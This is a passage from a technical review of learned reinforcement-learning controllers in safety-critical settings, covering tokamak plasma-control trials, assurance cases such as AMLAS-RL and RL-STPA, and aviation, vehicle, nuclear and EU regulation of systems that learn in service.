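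In each of seven shots, researchers compared 100 milliseconds of learned control with the preceding 100 milliseconds of conventional control. Both typically kept the plasma within an average of 1 to 5 millimetres of its target, and the learned policy used less coil voltage every time. But the learned policy always ran second, so a gradual change in the plasma could account for part of the difference. The seven comparisons include only 0.7 seconds of learned control in total.

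In one longer window, the policy controlled the plasma well for 100 milliseconds. The plasma current then began to fall, as it does towards the end of a shot, and the plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the growing mismatch between the plasma and the training model. They expect that handling this phase will require a more robust controller or a model that adapts during the shot.

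In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested a policy for controlling the plasma's shape on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. They trained it in a simulator with random variations in temperature, coil currents and sensor noise. On DIII-D, the policy took over near the end of a shot to avoid disturbing other experiments. The first test lasted half a second and the next 3 seconds.

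During the 3-second test, Subbotin and colleagues switched off the conventional system that stabilises the plasma's vertical position, and the quality of control did not change. The plasma survived, but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended, partly because strong heating had raised the pressure above its level in the reference shot used for training. The researchers then changed how the simulator treated pressure, and the new policies kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre.

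Controlling a longer phase is difficult even in simulation. Adishchev and colleagues trained a policy to raise a plasma's current and density and form its final shape in a simulated 1.2-second run. In 1,024 test scenarios, the policy formed the required magnetic configuration in 86% of cases but kept it to the end in only 58%. For the highest target currents, it kept the configuration to the end in only 28%. Many of these targets may be physically impossible without extra heating. The researchers intend the policy for planning experiments, where a failure wastes only computing time.

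### Avoiding tearing instabilities on DIII-D

Seo and colleagues worked on a different cause of disruptions, the tearing instability, which forms when magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect. It can end a shot before any controller can suppress it, so the aim is to prevent it. Higher plasma pressure produces more fusion power but tends to make the instability more likely. In some conditions, lowering the pressure can also trigger it.

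No physical simulation was fast enough for training, so the researchers used a neural network fitted to data from past DIII-D shots. From the current plasma and the planned control settings, it predicts the pressure $\beta_N$ and the likelihood $T$ of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds ahead. The learner adjusts the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

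With a threshold $k$ of 0.5, the learner receives a reward of 2.3 for a pressure of 2.3 when the predicted likelihood is 0.4, but −0.1 when it is 0.6. The learner loses the whole reward for pressure when the predicted likelihood exceeds the threshold, so it has a strong incentive to keep that likelihood just below $k$.

In a comparison shot with conventional control, a tearing instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. Seo and colleagues describe four shots with learned control:

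| Shot | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193277 | $k = 0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| 193280 | $k = 0.5$ | No disruption before the planned end of the main phase |
| 193281 | $k = 0.7$ | No disruption before the planned end of the main phase |
| 193282 | Additional radio-frequency heating | Disruption after an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current |

The most cautious setting failed because of a limit outside the learned policy. Operators had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in an efficient state called H-mode, but the training had not included this minimum. The prediction network could detect the coming instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy commanded a further reduction in power, but the power was already at the minimum. A policy trained with the limit could have learned to act earlier, which is the same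 reason PS2-RL trains its task policy together with its safety layer.

In that session, all but one of the shots before the learned controller took over had disrupted. The comparison is biased towards the learned controller, because in some of those earlier shots the instability appeared before the learned controller was due to start, whereas every shot that counts as learned control had survived until then. The evidence that the likelihood stayed below its threshold is also weakened because Seo and colleagues calculated the likelihood with the same network that they had used for training. The plasma's survival is independent evidence, but it comes from only a few shots.

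*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) used a statistical search, not reinforcement learning, to change the heating plan between shots instead of controlling the plasma during them. It reports that 4 of 8 shots avoided tearing, which had developed in 47 of 61 similar past shots (77%). The result is promising but could be due to luck, since there would be about a 9% chance of at least four stable shots in eight if the true tearing rate were still 77%.

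### When a safeguard does nothing

DIII-D now has a common software framework, PACMAN, for learned predictors and controllers. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes its protections. PACMAN checks whether measurements are plausible and recent. If an essential measurement is missing, the affected controller issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, PACMAN passes on neither and informs the operators. It also keeps every command within fixed limits, for instance on beam power and gas flow.

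One controller run in this framework was a reinforcement learner that adjusted the heating to follow a pressure target. Its developers had trained it in a simulator, and on the machine it could set the heating power only within PACMAN's limits.

Another controller handles tearing instabilities more simply than Seo and colleagues' policy. A neural network estimates the probability of an instability, and fixed rules determine the response. For example, when the probability rises above 10%, one microwave source turns to heat the region where the instability would form, and above 20% a second source does the same. Engineers can inspect and adjust these rules directly, although the rules still depend on a learned prediction.

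Withholding a command is safe only if the plasma remains stable without it. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead. Real-DRL's teacher avoids this problem by bringing the robot back, but this requires a good enough physics model. PACMAN is also too slow for the vertical drifts that Xing and colleagues studied, which can cause a disruption in less than a millisecond.

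### From short trials to continuous operation

An industrial controller has to work for months or years, through wear, maintenance and changing conditions, but the trials described here lasted between a fraction of a second and a few hours. By the earlier rule for failure-free runs, two hours without a failure rule out only rates above 1.5 failures per hour, even if the policy and the conditions stay the same. Showing that a controller fails less than once a year would take three years without a failure on one machine, or about three and a half months on each of ten identical machines.

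When a monitor corrects one action in eight, even years of safe operation provide little evidence of how the policy would behave if the monitor failed.

Learned predictions are easier to introduce into a working plant than learned control, because a wrong prediction does not change the chemical dose or open a valve unless someone acts on it. Engineers can therefore compare predictions with what happens before they let a learner control any equipment. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) applied prediction methods from reinforcement learning to a drinking-water treatment plant. The plant's sensor data was noisy and often incomplete, and the plant switched between operating modes, such as producing water and backwashing its filters. These conditions make it difficult to keep learning during operation.

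## Hazard analysis, assurance cases and regulation

The evidence that a learned controller is safe may include a proof about a model, a statistical bound from simulated runs and a few hours of trouble-free operation. To decide whether the controller is safe enough to use, engineers must still list the accidents that could happen, set a limit on how often each may occur, and check whether the evidence shows that the whole system, including the people and equipment around the controller, meets those limits.

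### From a hazard to evidence

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and an accident as the harm that occurs when a hazard is not sufficiently under control. In the paper's example, the hazard is high-pressure gas in a canister, and the accident is the canister bursting. A stronger canister or a relief valve reduces the risk. Safety engineers usually include an accident's severity in risk, whereas the earlier sections used "risk" to mean probability alone.

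A safety requirement is a condition that the system must meet to keep a hazard under control. A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable a protective function has to be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels. For a device that has to act at most once a year, SIL 1 means a 1–10% chance that it fails when needed, and these figures are ten times lower at each higher level.

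An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal in a stated environment. When the goal is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

Suppose a learned policy controls the flow into a tank of toxic liquid. A separate float switch closes the inlet if the level gets too high. The chain from hazard to evidence might look like this:

| Step | Example |
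|---|---|
| Hazard | Toxic liquid overflows from the tank |
| Requirement for the system | At most one overflow in 100 years |
| Requirement for the switch | Fails at most one time in 100 (SIL 2) |
| Claim about the policy | Lets the level reach the switch at most once a year |
| Evidence for the claim | Three years of operation in which the level never reached the switch |
| Assumptions | The policy and the switch do not fail for the same reason, and future conditions resemble those of the three years |

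By the earlier rule for failure-free runs, three years without an event support a rate below one per year at 95% confidence. Without the switch, the policy alone would have to meet the 100-year requirement, which would take 300 years without an event to show by the same rule. The shorter test is enough only if the policy and the switch fail independently. If both read the level from the same sensor, one broken sensor can disable both.

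### What is acceptably safe?

In a traditional safety case, engineers predict how a system will behave and derive constraints from those predictions. Bragg and Habli point out that a controller that keeps learning may change its behavior over time, so the predictions can stop being true. They draw on Safety-II, an approach that judges a system by how well it copes with changing conditions as well as by whether it avoids known failures.

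Their top-level claim is that the learner is acceptably safe. Anyone who makes this claim has to specify what the system includes, where it will operate, and what level of risk is acceptable to the people it affects. Four further claims support it:

- The learner's current configuration is safe.
- When the learner changes its behaviour in response to a reward or a cost, it introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
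- If it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Moving to a fail-safe state can be dangerous, so it needs its own evidence. Bragg and Habli give the example of a self-driving car that keeps control until its speed or the road conditions make it safe to hand over to the driver.

The claim about changes in behaviour is the hardest to support. SafeAdapt's permitted parameter ranges and the statistical guarantees over repeated updates could serve as evidence for it, but both rest on narrow assumptions. A developer who freezes the policy before it enters service does not need this claim, so a frozen policy is much easier to assess.

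Bragg and Habli offer a structure for the argument but not the evidence to support it, and they list several open problems. Tight constraints on learning reduce the risk but may prevent the learner from finding an action safer than any its designers considered. Accident statistics come too late to prevent the first accident, so operators need warning signs that the system is drifting towards a hazard. Choosing these signs requires some understanding of why the policy acts as it does. They also consider letting the learner update its own safety case, which they call "highly contentious".

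### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for safety arguments and a process for collecting the supporting evidence during development. The full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) used the process to write a safety case for a learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

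AMLAS suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The paper demonstrates this version, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and spend as little time as possible in eight danger zones that could harm its cargo.

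**Safety scoping** sets the requirements for the system. The team carried out a HAZOP study, a standard technique in which experts consider how a system might deviate from its intended operation. They concluded that about 20 time steps in the danger zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. Collisions also endanger the staff who recover the vehicle. The team therefore required the vehicle to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones.

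The team next sets **safety requirements** for the learned component. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the vehicle's requirements apply to it unchanged. For an image classifier, the team might have to turn a limit on accidents into a limit on missed pedestrians. The team marks the limits on collisions and danger zones as conflicting with the shortest route to the goal, so the developers know that the reward will need a penalty or a separate cost.

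**Data management** normally produces data sets, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data, so the developers write plans for training and internal testing instead. Any simulator they use must reproduce the real machine's dynamics and cover its operating conditions. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see.

During model learning, the developers train a policy that receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The policy earns a reward for progress towards the goal and receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step in a danger zone and 10 for a collision. In the developers' tests, it appeared to meet all three requirements.

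The independent team carried out model verification. They ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also built a simplified Markov model from 5,000 runs and used a model checker on it to calculate the probabilities of success and collision.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in danger zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
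| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 (per mission) | At most 10% |
| Developers' random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy did not meet two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data-management stage to revise the plans.

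**Model deployment** would test the vehicle on complete deliveries and record the sequence of actions before each failure. For example, the policy might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which earns the full reward but could damage the cargo. Because the policy failed verification, Imrie and colleagues only outline this stage.

The process exposed a weakness, but the other results are less reassuring than Imrie and colleagues suggest. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, whereas the test results are averages. Many missions could have taken more than 20 steps even with an average of 15.9. The success rates are also too close to 60% to confirm that the requirement is met, since the margin of error is about three percentage points for 1,000 trials and about 1.4 for 5,000.

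The published formulas for the model checker also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The results suggest this is only a misprint, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to confirm it.

### RL-STPA and the drone

AMLAS-RL starts from hazards that a wider safety process has identified. RL-STPA, a method from Senczyszyn and colleagues, focuses on finding those hazards. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Older techniques, such as fault trees, trace accidents to failed components. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can also identify accidents in which every component works as designed.

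*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an earlier application of ordinary STPA to reinforcement learning for insulin injection. Three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023. The technology was still at the research stage, and the analysts did not consider the settings in which patients would use it.

Like ordinary STPA, RL-STPA begins with the losses to prevent. For the delivery drone described earlier, these are injury to people, damage to property, damage to the drone and a failed delivery. The hazards that could cause them are flying too close to an obstacle, missing the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Each hazard leads to a constraint, such as keeping at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

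Ordinary STPA then maps the system's controllers, commands and feedback. A single neural network has no separate parts for navigation and obstacle avoidance to put on such a map, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the mission into phases. The drone takes off and flies towards its destination, avoids obstacles, then descends and lands. They train one policy for the whole mission but test each phase separately with its own score. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the score is

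$$-5\,\frac{d_{\text{min}}-d}{d_{\text{min}}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $d_{\text{min}}$ the required distance. Passing at 0.2 metres instead of 0.25 therefore costs 1 point.

The analysts next ask how an action could cause a hazard. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there is nothing to avoid, react too late, or turn too weakly. Perturbation tests then show which of these failures occur. With a cluster of three trees, the drone's avoidance manoeuvres were too weak. In a wind of 9 metres per second, some were too weak and others too strong.

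Senczyszyn and colleagues used these findings to set limits on the drone's use and to change its training. They added a stage of 3 million training steps for each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. But their analysis does not support their conclusion that the original policy is safe in light winds. Flying too close to the tree is the first hazard on their list, and the drone did so even in still air. STPA assumes the worst case, in which a hazard leads to a loss, so the drone should not have passed until it kept its distance.

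Testing each phase from chosen starting points can also miss failures that depend on what happened in the phase before. A drone may land well from a standstill but badly when it arrives with leftover speed from avoiding a tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that RL-STPA relies on experts to choose the phases and cannot guarantee that it finds every way to fail.

### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

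A common objection to assurance cases is that their writers usually know which conclusion their employer wants, so they may collect evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

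The objection is particularly serious for learned policies because developers can choose among many training runs, disturbances and measures. The delivery vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of trials against a requirement of 60%, so a sceptical reader would want evidence that the requirement was set before the result was known.

AMLAS-RL addresses part of this objection by setting the requirements before training and keeping the verification plan from the developers. In the vehicle example, the independent team's tests found a problem that the developers' tests had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one demonstration by the method's designers.

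Leveson's remedy is to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead of arguing that it is safe. Some safety engineers build this into the assurance case by listing reasons each claim might be false and then trying to rule them out. For the tank, they would ask what could disable both the policy and the switch.

Defenders of assurance cases also argue that certification by fixed rules has the same problem in a less visible form. Bragg and Habli note that it also contains a safety argument, though an implicit one. A written argument at least lets outsiders compare the claims with the evidence, as with the vehicle's average time in danger zones. This helps only if a reviewer has the expertise to spot gaps between the two and the authority to reject the system.

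### Aviation

Aviation regulators assign each piece of software a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Conventional methods trace every line of code to a written requirement, but nobody can trace the weights of a neural network in this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, adds that the usual measure of how much code the tests have exercised is meaningless for a neural network, because a single input activates every neuron to some degree.

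The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, existing regulations should be adequate for learned systems in aircraft. Developers may collect data in service and retrain, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA treats systems that learn in service as a research topic and suggests they may need new regulations.

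The FAA approves methods for new applications case by case, starting with those where a failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. It has level D, the second lowest, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and the company agreed on the evidence needed to show that the network complies with the regulations.

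The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, concentrated on supervised learning and left reinforcement learning for a later edition. At first, EASA would not accept learned components at levels A or B. EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 in June, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and held a consultation on it until August 12.

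Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning will follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Their August 2025 presentation of the draft limited the first edition to supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to level C (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development in June 2026, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027. A frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning therefore has no dedicated aviation standard, though the FAA can consider it individually.

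The FAA also objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data covers the permitted conditions. A careful development process can still produce a bad policy, as happened with the delivery vehicle.

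### Road vehicles, nuclear power and machinery

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. A learned policy can also cause a crash without malfunctioning, for example at a kind of junction that was missing from its training. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI, including how to build an assurance argument for an AI system.

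These standards are not laws, and legal requirements vary by jurisdiction. The European Union requires approval before a manufacturer can sell an automated vehicle, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, manufacturers must check whether a software update affects an approved function and keep track of software versions. Both duties would be hard to meet if a vehicle's learned policy changed itself on the road.

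Nuclear regulators have so far published principles for learned controllers rather than detailed rules. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly issued *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which advises matching the level of scrutiny to the consequences of a failure and to the system's autonomy. It does not explain how a controller that keeps learning could be approved.

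For machinery, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against software that reconfigures itself during operation at SIL 2 and above. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is more permissive. It covers safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and requires an outside body to assess them. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves, and the machine must stay within its defined task and range of movement.

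### The EU AI Act and learning in service

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components used in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate and robust. EASA (2026) explains that the act applies to aviation through changes to existing aviation law. It applies to motor vehicles in a similar way.

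The act permits high-risk systems to continue learning in service. Providers must limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider described them beforehand and included them in the original one. For example, a provider could let a power-grid controller adjust, within a documented range, how early it reduces the load on a line. If the controller began disconnecting customers, which the documentation did not mention, the provider might need a new assessment.

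EU law on AI and machinery allows some learning in service under certain conditions, whereas aviation authorities do not yet have an established way to approve it. Even where the law allows it, the manufacturer of a learning machine would still need technical evidence to support Bragg and Habli's claim that no change in the machine's behaviour introduces a new hazard.
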